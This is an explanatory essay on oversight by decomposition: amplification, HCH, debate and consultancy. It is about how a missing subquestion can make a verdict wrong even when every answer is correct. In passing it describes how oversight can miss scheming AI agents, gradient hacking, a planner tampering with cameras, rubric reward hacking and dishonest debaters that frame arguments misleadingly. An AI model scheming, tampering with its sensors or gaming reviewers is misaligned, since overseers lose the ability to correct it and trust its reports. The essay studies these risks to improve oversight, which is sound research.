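# Oversight by decomposition and the subquestions nobody asks

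## How a judgement is split into subquestions, and how one goes missing

Oversight by decomposition is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that no one person can judge as a whole. An overseer, the person or trusted model whose judgement the method relies on, replaces one hard question with several easier ones and combines the answers into a verdict. Researchers usually classify these methods as "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight". With any of these methods, the verdict can be wrong even when every answer is right, because an important question was never asked.

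Developers need such methods because training an AI system requires a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones, and that signal is often a person's opinion. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called some tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A person can't perform such a task or take in enough of it to grade an attempt. Waiting for the outcome is slow; Christiano et al. put the delay at ten years for the long-term health of a transit system. Grading something easier, such as how satisfied users say they are, gives the system an incentive to manipulate users into saying they are satisfied.

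Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the more everyday example of a legal contract of several thousand pages written by an AI system. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but a person could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI system had picked out as flawed. The general method is to reduce any question that is too hard to supervise to questions that the researchers hypothesise people can supervise, though they add that people may be biased even on fairly simple ones. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), most existing protocols split tasks this way, and splitting is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. That condition applies to each piece separately and doesn't ensure that the pieces together make up the whole.

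### Amplification, HCH, debate and consultancy

Amplification lets the overseer delegate. In the version Christiano and colleagues describe, a human expert H receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and gives it to a copy of the AI system X, which returns an answer. H does this a fixed number of times and then writes the overall answer. X trains on those overall answers until it can produce them unaided. H then has better assistants and can take on harder questions. The scheme assumes that a person directing several copies of X does better than one copy alone. In their example, H compares two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what risks each one carries. H also has to weigh the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts.

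HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal that amplification aims to approximate. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, an introductory essay, describes a person called Hannah who can pass any subquestion to a copy of herself. That copy can pass parts of it to further copies, and so on, in a tree of unlimited depth. As far as each copy can tell, her answers come back instantly. The thought experiment removes slow or clumsy assistants and leaves only a person deciding, at every branch, what to ask next.

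In debate, as proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. Each states its answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the hope is that lying will be harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge deciding alone might have chosen Bali without considering the passport.

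Consultancy is debate without the opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for debate. The judge sees two possible answers and talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of them. A coin flip decides whether that is the right one. The judge may ask questions and chooses when to stop. To keep the comparison fair, the consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

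In debate and consultancy, the judge's subquestions are whatever points somebody happened to raise, rather than a list written at the start.

### The sufficiency claim

A decomposition replaces one question by a set of subquestions whose answers somebody combines into an answer to it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts amplification into compact notation, with a hard question $Q$, simpler questions $Q_i$ and answers $A_i$, which the user combines in order to "guess" the answer to $Q$. Something has to license that guess. Write $M$ for the main answer, for instance "this update is safe to release". An overseer who concludes $M$ from the answers $A_1$ to $A_n$ also holds one further belief:

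$$\text{if } A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n, \text{ then } M.$$

The sufficiency claim is that the answers to the listed subquestions are enough to settle the main question. A missing subquestion is one that the decomposition omits and whose answer could change the overall answer. If one exists, $A_1$ to $A_n$ can all be true while $M$ is false, so the sufficiency claim fails.

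Sometimes a person can prove that a split leaves out no question that matters. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) discusses assurance cases, the structured arguments that engineers write to justify confidence in a system. To show that event *a* precedes event *b* in a model of a system's behaviour, an engineer can show that *a* precedes some third event *c* and that *c* precedes *b*. Precedence is transitive, so no further question could matter. In general, an engineer can infer the top-level goal if every piece of evidence is adequate for the goal it supports and every split into subgoals is sound. Good answers to the subquestions satisfy only the first of these conditions.

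Few splits are as tidy as that one. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) support the claim that a software test process is sound with three subclaims: the means of judging test outcomes is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. They add a sufficiency claim, which they call a "side claim", that these three conditions cover all the threats to the testing process. They want separate evidence for it, like the evidence engineers gather when they search for hazards. When an argument covers a list of components or hazards, they want evidence that the list is complete. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, they suggest a placeholder reading "something missing here" as a reminder. In current practice, they write, the subclaims often support the parent claim strongly without ensuring it.

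The transit example shows how easy it is to leave this claim out. Usefulness, cost and risk make a sensible list, and Christiano and colleagues break usefulness and cost down further, into questions about bottlenecks, maintenance and interest rates. They don't state in the list that nothing else matters, and the printed version ends in an ellipsis. Their training scheme doesn't need the subquestions to be sufficient, since it makes progress whenever the subanswers help at all. But an overseer who approves a design based on those answers is claiming that they are sufficient, probably without noticing.

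Writing down the claim that a list of subquestions is sufficient lets people challenge it, but doesn't settle whether it is true. An overseer could add "is this list complete?" as another subquestion and split that up too. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* allows for something similar by treating "how do I decompose this question?" as a question that can itself be decomposed. But the list she uses to test for completeness must also be sufficient, so at some point somebody has to judge a list sufficient without splitting that judgement up further.

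### Four faults

The simplest fault is a wrong answer to a subquestion. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent reviewing an organisation's software subscriptions. The agent notices that most activity comes from service accounts, which programs use rather than people, but then includes only human logins in its comparison, so a heavily used tool looks unused. Anyone who checks that answer against the usage data will find the mistake. Checking is harder when the subquestion is a matter of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of how relevant a particular experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. Experts are likely to disagree on hard cases of this sort.

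Even when each subquestion is answered correctly, combining the answers badly can produce a wrong judgement. If the answers are averaged, for example, nine small merits can outweigh one fatal flaw. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this problem in rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an AI system's replies. A rubric in effect splits the question "is this a good reply?" into subquestions. The experiment keeps the criteria fixed and varies the rule for combining them. Under the rule that the paper calls explicit aggregation, training on medical questions raised the model's score on the rubric's own criteria, but its score on whether the reply gets the decision right for the particular user fell below that of the untrained model. This second score covers, among other things, whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in the text. A language model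 assigned both scores, so the finding doesn't have the authority of a clinician's assessment.

In the subscription review, the agent correctly finds that a tool is cheap and barely used, and that cancelling it would close the budget gap. But no subquestion covered integrations, and cancelling the tool would break one that another tool depends on, which the organisation is keeping. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of course notes on AI safety, describes a milder case, in which a language model summarises a book page by page and then summarises the summaries. The final summary may miss the high-level plot, which need not appear on any single page.

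*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why gaps like these are common. A rubric's writer can list the facts and disclaimers a good answer should include, but it is much harder to list all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false. In the rubrics studied, most of the reward went to things that should be present. The same difficulty probably applies to other decompositions, since an overseer writing subquestions faces the same open-ended list of ways to fail.

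A slanted decomposition is a set of subquestions whose choice, grouping or wording favours one answer, even when every reply is correct. The slant can be unintentional. Suppose the reviewing agent asks what each contract costs per month. The figures are correct, but they don't show that one annual contract renews automatically next week, so the wording favours leaving that contract alone. Grouping can have the same effect. If the overseer of the transit designs asks separately about construction cost, maintenance cost and disruption, but asks only one question about usefulness, the cheaper design might win three to one. With one question about cost and three about usefulness (routes, capacity, reliability), the other design might win on the same facts.

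Missing subquestions and slanted decompositions overlap, since leaving out a question is one way to slant a decomposition. A missing subquestion has to be found and added, but a slanted decomposition may already include every relevant question and only need them regrouped or reworded. Rechecking the answers doesn't help in either case.

### A software update that passes every check

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An overseer has to decide whether a software update is safe to release, and she asks three questions. Does the new code do what its specification requires? Does it avoid opening any security hole? Can engineers quickly restore the previous version of the program if something breaks? Her AI assistants look into each and report "yes", and each "yes" is 95% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three answers are right is

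$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86.$$

She writes down 86% and releases the update.

Nobody asked what the update does to old stored data, the records that customers saved under earlier versions. Suppose that question has an even chance of a bad answer, whatever the truth about the other three. An update that corrupts customers' records is not safe, so the true figure is

$$0.86 \times 0.5 \approx 0.43.$$

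Her 86% was the probability that $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are all true, and she read it as the probability of $M$. When $M$ requires every listed answer to be true, the two are related by

$$P(M) = P(A_1, \dots, A_n) \times P(M \mid A_1, \dots, A_n).$$

The second factor measures how far the sufficiency claim can be trusted, given the answers. The overseer stopped after the first factor and so unintentionally set the second to 1, when in this case it was 0.5.

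If an auditor reruns her tests, repeats the security review, rehearses the rollback and redoes the multiplication, he will find nothing wrong, because he is checking only the steps she took. Random spot checks have the same limit. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule against one of its $J$ requirements, picked at random. A schedule that violates a requirement on the list fails the check with probability at least $1/J$, but the check cannot detect a violation of a requirement that was left off.

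Better answers don't remove the gap either. If each "yes" is 99% likely to be right, her figure rises to 97% and the true one to about 49%. With perfect answers, she would be certain the update was safe when the true chance was 50%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that correlated uncertainty makes it difficult to combine separate judgements into an overall safety assessment, and the three answers here might well be correlated. If each is 95% likely to be right, her figure would be 95% if their errors always coincided and 85% if they never did. The true figure is half of hers, so the update is more likely unsafe than safe in both cases.

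If she had asked the fourth question, a "no" would have stopped the release. A "yes" as reliable as the others would have lowered her stated confidence from 86% to 81%, still nearly double the real figure. Anyone who then compared the two reviews by their stated confidence would wrongly pick the one that left a question out.

The omission matters because the risk to old data is 50%. If it were 1%, the true figure would be 85%, and leaving it out would make little difference. The three questions, their answers and the 86% look the same either way. But an opponent in a debate is not limited to the three answers. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explicitly allows it to attack the decomposition itself, so it could bring up the stored data, much as Alaska's advocate brought up the passport. The remaining questions for the evidence are whether an overseer can notice the gap when everything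 in front of her is sound and, if she can't, whether an opposing AI system can reveal it to her.

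## Theory: what an overseer who chooses the subquestions can and cannot detect

Amplification and HCH assume that people can answer a hard question by answering easier ones. Researchers call this assumption the factored cognition hypothesis. It holds that any task can be split into smaller tasks, and those split again, until somebody can do each of the smallest ones directly. The hypothesis doesn't specify who does the splitting, but this makes a large difference to whether an overseer can catch a missing subquestion.

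### Finding a tree and checking one

In a comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah separated two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that a person can either answer any question $Q$ correctly straight away or break it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer. The weak version is that every question with a correct answer $A$ has some tree of subquestions that a person could check. The person can verify the answer at each leaf, where the splitting stops, and can verify the answer at each branching point if they assume the answers below it are correct. Shah adds that the person never accepts a wrong answer when the subanswers are right.

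Under the strong version, the overseer has to find the tree of subquestions herself, whereas under the weak version she only has to follow one she is given. Following can be much easier than finding, as mathematical proofs show. One proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with any finite set of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. None of the primes in the set divides the result, so the set is missing at least one prime. Most people with some school mathematics can follow this, but far fewer, starting from nothing, would think to ask whether they could use any finite set of primes to find a new one.

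In Shah's analysis, HCH needs the strong version because each copy of Hannah must come up with her own subquestions. Amplification needs it too, since a person who chooses subquestions badly gives the model bad answers to learn from. Debate needs only the weak version, so it relies less on the human and more on the AI debaters, who must be capable enough to find the whole tree. An honest debater can then lay out the subquestions and their answers, claim that the main answer follows, and repeat this further down the tree until the judge reaches something she can check.

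In Shah's view, whether the weak version implies the strong one depends on how much computation a person may use to search through possible trees for one that checks out. Rafael Harth, who has tried to formalize the hypothesis, offers a toy case in which a person can look at 100 randomly picked candidate splits, and only one of all the candidates is easy enough to use. With 10,000 candidates, she has a 1% chance of finding it. Harth also doubts that Hannah could delegate the question of what to ask, because people tend to think of good subquestions after partly answering earlier ones, so working out the next question may be most of the work. Shah is less worried, because the trees that amplification is meant to approximate are enormous, perhaps $2^{100}$ copies, and something close to brute force might succeed at that scale, though nobody can run such a tree to find out.

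### The implication is a statement too

An overseer who can't find a usable split knows she is stuck, but one with an incomplete list of subquestions may believe she has finished. Shah's bracketed condition rules out this second case by assumption. Someone who never accepts a wrong answer on the basis of right subanswers would have refused to approve the software update after three correct replies. The strong version makes a similar assumption, that she combines the subanswers into the right answer. Both versions therefore assume that people can tell when a list is insufficient.

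Harth's definition of an explanation shows where this assumption enters. An explanation for a statement $s$ is a sequence of statements $(s_1, \dots, s_n, s_{n+1})$ in which the last one is

$$s_{n+1} = \text{“}s_1, \dots, s_n \text{ imply } s\text{”}.$$

This last statement is the sufficiency claim, added to the list. Anyone who disputes $s$ must now dispute an item on the list, possibly $s_{n+1}$.

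Harth also gives each statement a difficulty, meaning how hard it is for a particular person to verify. The implication has its own difficulty, which can be high even when every other statement is easy to verify. The three checks on the software update were routine, but to verify that they were enough, the overseer would have needed to know everything that can make an update unsafe, which is close to her original question. Splitting a question can therefore leave most of its difficulty in the implication, which an overseer may not check if she thinks of the split as a list of questions.

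### Two situations with the same answers

Suppose the overseer does look, but can see only the answers. The following argument is this report's own, not a published result. Take two situations, $W$ and $W'$. In both, the software update passes the same three checks as before, but it preserves the customers' old records in $W$ and corrupts them in $W'$. The overseer never asks about old records.

1. She starts with the same information in $W$ and $W'$, so she asks the same first question.
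2. The correct answer is the same in both, so her notes are the same, and so is her next question. This continues for as long as she asks questions. Choosing each one in the light of earlier answers doesn't help unless some answer leads her to the old records.
3. When she stops, she has the same record of questions and answers in both situations. Call it $r$, and let $f$ be the rule that turns a record into a verdict. Her verdict is $f(r)$ in $W$ and $f(r)$ in $W'$.
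4. The update is safe in $W$ and unsafe in $W'$. A verdict of "safe" is wrong in $W'$, and a verdict of "unsafe" is wrong in $W$.

The only assumption about $f$ is that it uses nothing except $r$, so $f$ could be a checklist, an experienced engineer or an AI system far more capable than either. More time thinking about $r$ doesn't help, and neither does a second reviewer who reads the same record.

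The argument also holds when the overseer picks some of her questions at random. Let $q$ be the chance that she asks at least one question whose answer differs between $W$ and $W'$. Until she does, the two reviews run identically, so her chance of approving the update in $W$ can exceed her chance of approving it in $W'$ by at most $q$. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{reject} \mid W) + P(\text{approve} \mid W') \geq 1 - q.$$

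If $q$ is zero, the two error rates add up to at least 100%, and she could do as well by tossing a coin. If $q$ is 30% and she never rejects the sound update, she approves the damaging one at least 70% of the time.

She can still know that lists like hers are often incomplete. If one in five past releases went badly wrong after passing the same three checks, she should be less confident. But she would have to lower her confidence equally in $W$ and in $W'$, so she still couldn't tell whether this particular list is incomplete.

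The argument also depends on the record containing no clue about the old data. If a tester who was asked only about rollback also mentions an odd error message from an old account, the records may differ, and even a vague remark might prompt the overseer to ask the right question. Such remarks are less likely when testers give yes-or-no answers.

### Ways of looking for the missing question

The obvious remedy is to add "what have we left out?" to the list of subquestions. The correct reply is the same in $W$ and $W'$, since the list lacks a question about old records in both. The reply helps by prompting the overseer to ask that question, whose answer does differ between $W$ and $W'$. So the remedy works if whoever answers can think of the old records. Assuming that this reply will be correct, as the other replies were, presupposes that the problem is already solved.

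If the assistant replies "nothing", how much that should reassure the overseer depends on how well the assistant finds gaps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the list lacks a question that would change the verdict, and that the assistant never raises a false alarm. If the assistant would name a real gap 90% of the time, hearing "nothing" lowers the chance of a gap to about 9%. If it would name a real gap only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 44%. The overseer can't tell from the current review which assistant she has, so she needs past lists whose gaps later came to light. Experiments on how well people notice missing branches, described in a later section, give some reason to expect the lower detection rate when the assistant is a person.

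Another remedy is to have several people write their lists independently. If each has a 60% chance of overlooking the old records and their oversights are independent, the chance that all five overlook them is

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08.$$

Now suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that the question would not occur to anyone with their training, and that otherwise each person misses it one time in three. Each person on their own still has a 60% chance of overlooking it, because $0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.6$. But the chance that all five do is now

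$$0.4 + 0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.40.$$

Recruiting more people barely reduces this. They might all miss the same question because they trained in the same place or read the same description of the update. The assumption of independence looks least plausible in HCH, where everyone in the tree is a copy of Hannah. A copy working on an unusual subquestion might still come across the old records by accident, but no copy will ask a question that Hannah would never think of in any context.

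Taking five lists helps only if the overseer asks every question that appears on any of them, or at least looks seriously at the unusual ones. If she goes by majority vote, she will approve the release even when one person asks about old records and finds a problem, as long as the other four find nothing wrong.

The overseer could also let the AI assistant propose the split. This moves her from the strong version of the hypothesis towards the weak one, because she no longer has to find the tree. It could help a lot if the assistant knows much more about software than she does, but the assistant has to know that old records matter and include them in its proposal. She still has to judge whether the list is sufficient, and she didn't write this one.

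Whether the assistant proposes subquestions the overseer would miss may depend on its training. If the developer rewards it for proposals that the overseer approves of, a list with a gap she can't see earns at least as much as the complete list would. Including an awkward question could even lower the reward, because the list then takes longer to work through and is more likely to produce bad news. More generally, as Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving describe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, training AI systems on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

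### Drawing out what the assistant knows

A more ambitious reply is that the overseer needn't think of the question if the answers she gets already reflect everything her assistants know. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case with the same structure as $W$ and $W'$. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to pictures people like. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. A good future and a faked one can produce the same picture, but the prediction model may contain information about which it is. In 2021 they regarded eliciting that information as an open problem and as central to aligning powerful systems.

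Paul Christiano had earlier tried to define what it would take for an overseer to have all of that knowledge. *Towards formalizing universality* compares a question-answering system $A$, which could be an overseer with a team of assistants, with some other computation $C$, such as the model she supervises. We find out what $A$ believes by asking it. $C$ may not answer questions, or may not answer honestly, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can work out from its moves what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 when given the number 113327, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, we might conclude that it knows the number is prime.

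He then needs a way to say that $A$ is better informed than $C$. It would be too much to ask that $A$ be more accurate about everything, since even learning a true fact can push some of one's other beliefs in the wrong direction. He uses the viewpoint of an observer instead. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the observer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for those of $A$ and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those of $C$. Then $A$ "dominates" $C$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple piece of information $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

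$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\right].$$

This means that an observer who hears both opinions will still expect $X$ to be whatever $A$ expects. If $A$ gives the update a 10% chance of being safe and $C$ gives it 90%, her estimate is 10%. No fixed system could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets $A$ grow with $C$, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than $C$. He calls $A$ "ascription universal" if it dominates every $C$ in this way. *Nuances with ascription universality* treats the idea as a formal account of honesty, in which a system's stated beliefs are as informative as any other method of working out what it believes.

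Suppose $C$ wrote the software update and knows, in some sense that a reasonable method would reveal, that it corrupts old records. If $A$ is universal, its answer to "is this update safe?" must take the corruption into account, even if nobody listed a question about old records. The indistinguishability argument no longer applies, because $A$'s verdict depends on the answers to the listed questions and also on what $C$ knows, which differs between $W$ and $W'$.

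Christiano sketches how HCH might manage this in an easy case. Suppose $C$ searches for a program that predicts past observations well, then uses it on new cases. The program applies rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If HCH has access to the past observations, it can follow the program's deductions and see that the rules make those observations likely. By Bayes' theorem, the rules are then probably true, so HCH can adopt them and reach the program's conclusions itself. The task is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom, because HCH would also have to work out which arrangements of atoms correspond to facts about the people in it.

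The definition depends on the observer, so it protects less well against missing questions. Christiano points out that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. He also accepts that if $A$ is universal, the observer only knows that she has no reason to expect $C$ to trick it, not that $C$ will fail. An observer who has never thought about stored data might trust $A$ over $C$ on the safety of the update and be wrong. Her belief that $A$ captures everything useful in $C$ would then be a sufficiency claim about the whole system, and she might have no better way to check it than she had with the three questions.

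Christiano also acknowledges that there may be questions nobody can put into the language $A$ uses, although these sometimes have consequences that people can ask about. He doesn't define which ways of inferring beliefs are "reasonable", and calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition. His practical candidates include debates in which the debaters train jointly with $C$, and HCH combined with tools for inspecting a model's internals. He thinks none of them is plausibly universal without a further mechanism. Even the idealised versions would need to restrict what the people in them can see, because arbitrary complex inputs are likely to make people behave badly. That restriction removes some of those people's know-how.

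Universality is also limited to what $C$ knows. If neither the model nor anyone else has considered what the update does to old records, the overseer has no knowledge to elicit and again cannot tell $W$ from $W'$.

### When ten studies share an assumption

Everything so far assumed that the overseer gets clear and correct answers. Bowkis et al. consider the harder decision of whether to deploy a new AI agent based on research done largely by earlier agents. To inform this decision, researchers want an overall estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. Bowkis et al. argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it. They doubt that existing oversight protocols can fix this, for two reasons.

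The first is that some subtasks still require contested judgements, such as how relevant an experiment is, but current protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask. If people misjudge an experiment's relevance, every safety assessment that relies on it could be invalid. This closely resembles the difficulty with Harth's implication statement, because the experiment may be flawless and the dispute is about what follows from it. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often the subtasks in alignment research are easier to judge than the whole.

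The other problem is recombining the answers to the subquestions. Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so recombining the pieces is straightforward. In a safety assessment, each piece gives a probability, and the errors in different pieces tend to be correlated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each present evidence that the new agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Someone who treats the ten papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low when it is much higher.

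The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Suppose the new agent *is* scheming, and that each of ten studies has a 10% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10},$$

or one in ten billion. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, that there is a 5% chance it is false, and that if it is false every one of them misses the scheming. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher. Nobody would discover this by reviewing the studies one at a time. Each can still have a 10% chance of failing, made up of the 5% chance that the assumption is false and a chance of about 5.3% of missing the scheming when it is true:

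$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053 \approx 0.10.$$

Ten more studies of the same kind would leave the risk at 5%.

Each study interprets its evidence on the assumption that the theory of agent behaviour is right, and nobody asks whether it is. When a scheming agent passes all ten studies because the theory is wrong, the reviewers see the same ten reassuring results they would see with a safe agent. They would do better to test the assumption directly, though somebody first has to notice that the studies share it. If a test would expose a false assumption four times out of five, and the developers held back the agent whenever it did, the 5% would fall to 1%.

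Some connections between studies are easy to spot, for instance when two papers use the same technique for inspecting a model. Bowkis and colleagues expect others to stay hidden. The agents that produced the studies may share weights and training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the field may share concepts and methods. Comparing the studies in pairs isn't always enough, because a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third is set to heads when they match and tails when they don't, no coin gives any information about any other, but any two determine the third.

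Dependencies can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a new agent that learns to manipulate its own training, known as gradient hacking. Every earlier paper that had declared gradient hacking out of scope would then fail at once. The researchers did think of the question, and each had a sensible reason for leaving it to somebody else. An overseer who combined their results without collecting these exclusions would have an incomplete list of subquestions, even though no individual researcher had made a mistake.

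One partial remedy, suggested by Bloomfield and Rushby's work on assurance cases, is to draw the dependencies as a network of probabilities so that reviewers can see them. This should help with the connections somebody has noticed. Another option is to have an agent pick a few key papers and base the assessment on those, which leaves far fewer connections to model. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the overseer then has to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most, much as she would if the agent had written her list of subquestions.

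## Theory: why an opposing debater might name the missing question

An overseer who never asks about old records gets the same answers whether a software update preserves those records or corrupts them. A debate adds a second AI system, which can bring up the records without waiting for a question. It also has a reason to bring them up, because doing so should win the debate if the records are at risk.

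### The rules of the 2018 game

In the zero-sum game that Irving et al. propose, where one debater's gain is always the other's loss, each debater chooses its own answer, and the two may choose the same one. The debate then follows a single line of argument rather than covering everything relevant. In the holiday example, each debater gives only the reply it thinks strongest, so nobody lists Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. If Alaska's advocate answers "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", it should lose, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The full case for the best destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees one path through it. Irving et al. argue that if both debaters are strong, this path is evidence about the whole tree. They compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur can't judge a professional's moves but can count the score at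 the end and infer who is probably the better player.

The exchange should continue until one debater doubts that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a bad signal for when to stop, as the forgotten passport example shows.

### A weak judge and very strong debaters

To see how much such a game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

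With no debate, $H$ can settle only the questions it can work out alone. If one debater may submit a statement, $H$ can also settle questions that are hard to solve but easy to check once somebody supplies the solution. If an opponent may then reply, the proposer wins when there is some statement $x$ such that, for every reply $y$, the judge still accepts the answer to question $q$:

$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

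Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof is short because, by a standard theorem, every PSPACE question can be rewritten as an alternating chain of this kind, and the chain can be read as the moves of a game.

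Irving et al. illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It must split its total, so it claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so the opponent challenges the second. The debater splits that into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the opponent challenges the two. After two more splits they are arguing about whether 15 is prime, which the judge can check. When a total is false, at least one of the figures it splits into must also be false, so the debater cannot hide the error. Checking a claim about the number of primes below $2^{100}$ takes 100 splits, although the range contains about $10^{30}$ numbers.

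The theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, so it doesn't show that a particular engineer would be an adequate judge. Optimal play may also require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, though *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that need only a polynomial number. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments.

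Counting primes also avoids the problem of missing questions, because the judge can check that the two halves of a range add up to the whole range. The judge has no similar way to check that a list of subquestions for "is this update safe?" is complete. The formula does suggest how a debate could help, since "for every $y$" covers everything the opponent could say, including a question that isn't on the proposer's list.

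### One counterexample is enough

A sufficiency claim is much harder to confirm than to refute. Someone confirming that the three checks settle whether the update is safe has to consider everything else that could go wrong with it, whereas someone refuting the claim only has to name one such problem.

Suppose the proposer argues for releasing the update with three true answers, on the specification, security and rollback. The opponent gains nothing by disputing them. If the update corrupts old records, the opponent's best move is to say so. The judge, who would never have thought of the records, then only has to decide whether the danger is real and whether it matters. If an omitted question would change the verdict, one of the two sides benefits from raising it, and the judge doesn't need to know in advance which side that is.

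Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage over amplification, because debate can still work when no human could think of good subquestions. A debate can also be much shorter. If the judge can compare two destinations, a debate finds the best holiday in two steps, because the opponent names a better destination if there is one. An amplification tree that compares 1,000 destinations in pairs needs about ten levels. The researchers add that amplification could gain the same advantage if the part of the system that asks questions were trained as an adversary of the part that answers them.

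The 2018 debate game also favours the opponent, who needs to find a flaw in only one of the proposer's arguments. In competitive debating, by contrast, a speaker loses marks for leaving any argument unanswered. The game's rule is reasonable when the conclusion depends on every step, but less so when the proposer combines several pieces of weak evidence. For such cases, Irving et al. suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the proposer overstated it. For the update, the proposer would have to state how confident it was that nothing else matters. The overseer in the earlier example unknowingly set this number at 100%. A proposer that said 95% would lose to an opponent that could show an even chance of damage to old records.

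### What has to go right

To name the missing question, the opponent has to know about it already or find it during the debate. Irving and colleagues hope that training will push each debater to look for details the other has missed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on this method, including the key claim that the AI agent has become good at the debate game.

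The rules must also allow the opponent to attack the decomposition itself. An opponent that may dispute only the listed subclaims has nothing to dispute when they are all true. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran between people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, mostly about tricky physics problems. The dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. Their rules therefore permit objections to the overall structure of an argument as well as to particular claims.

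In one of their examples, again about primes, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If that range excludes 5, the subclaim is false, because 7 is the only prime in it. If the range includes 5, the subclaim is true, but 5 has been counted in both ranges and the subclaims no longer add up to the total. In the second case the honest debater has to object to the structure, because every subclaim is true.

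Even with this rule, an opponent who can only attack may be at a disadvantage. Barnes et al. had the impression that debates went worse when the dishonest side set the framework and the honest side could only criticise it. They changed the format so that both debaters present their own argument. If a decomposition is slanted, the opponent can then offer a fairer set of subquestions, which may persuade a judge more easily than a complaint about the first set.

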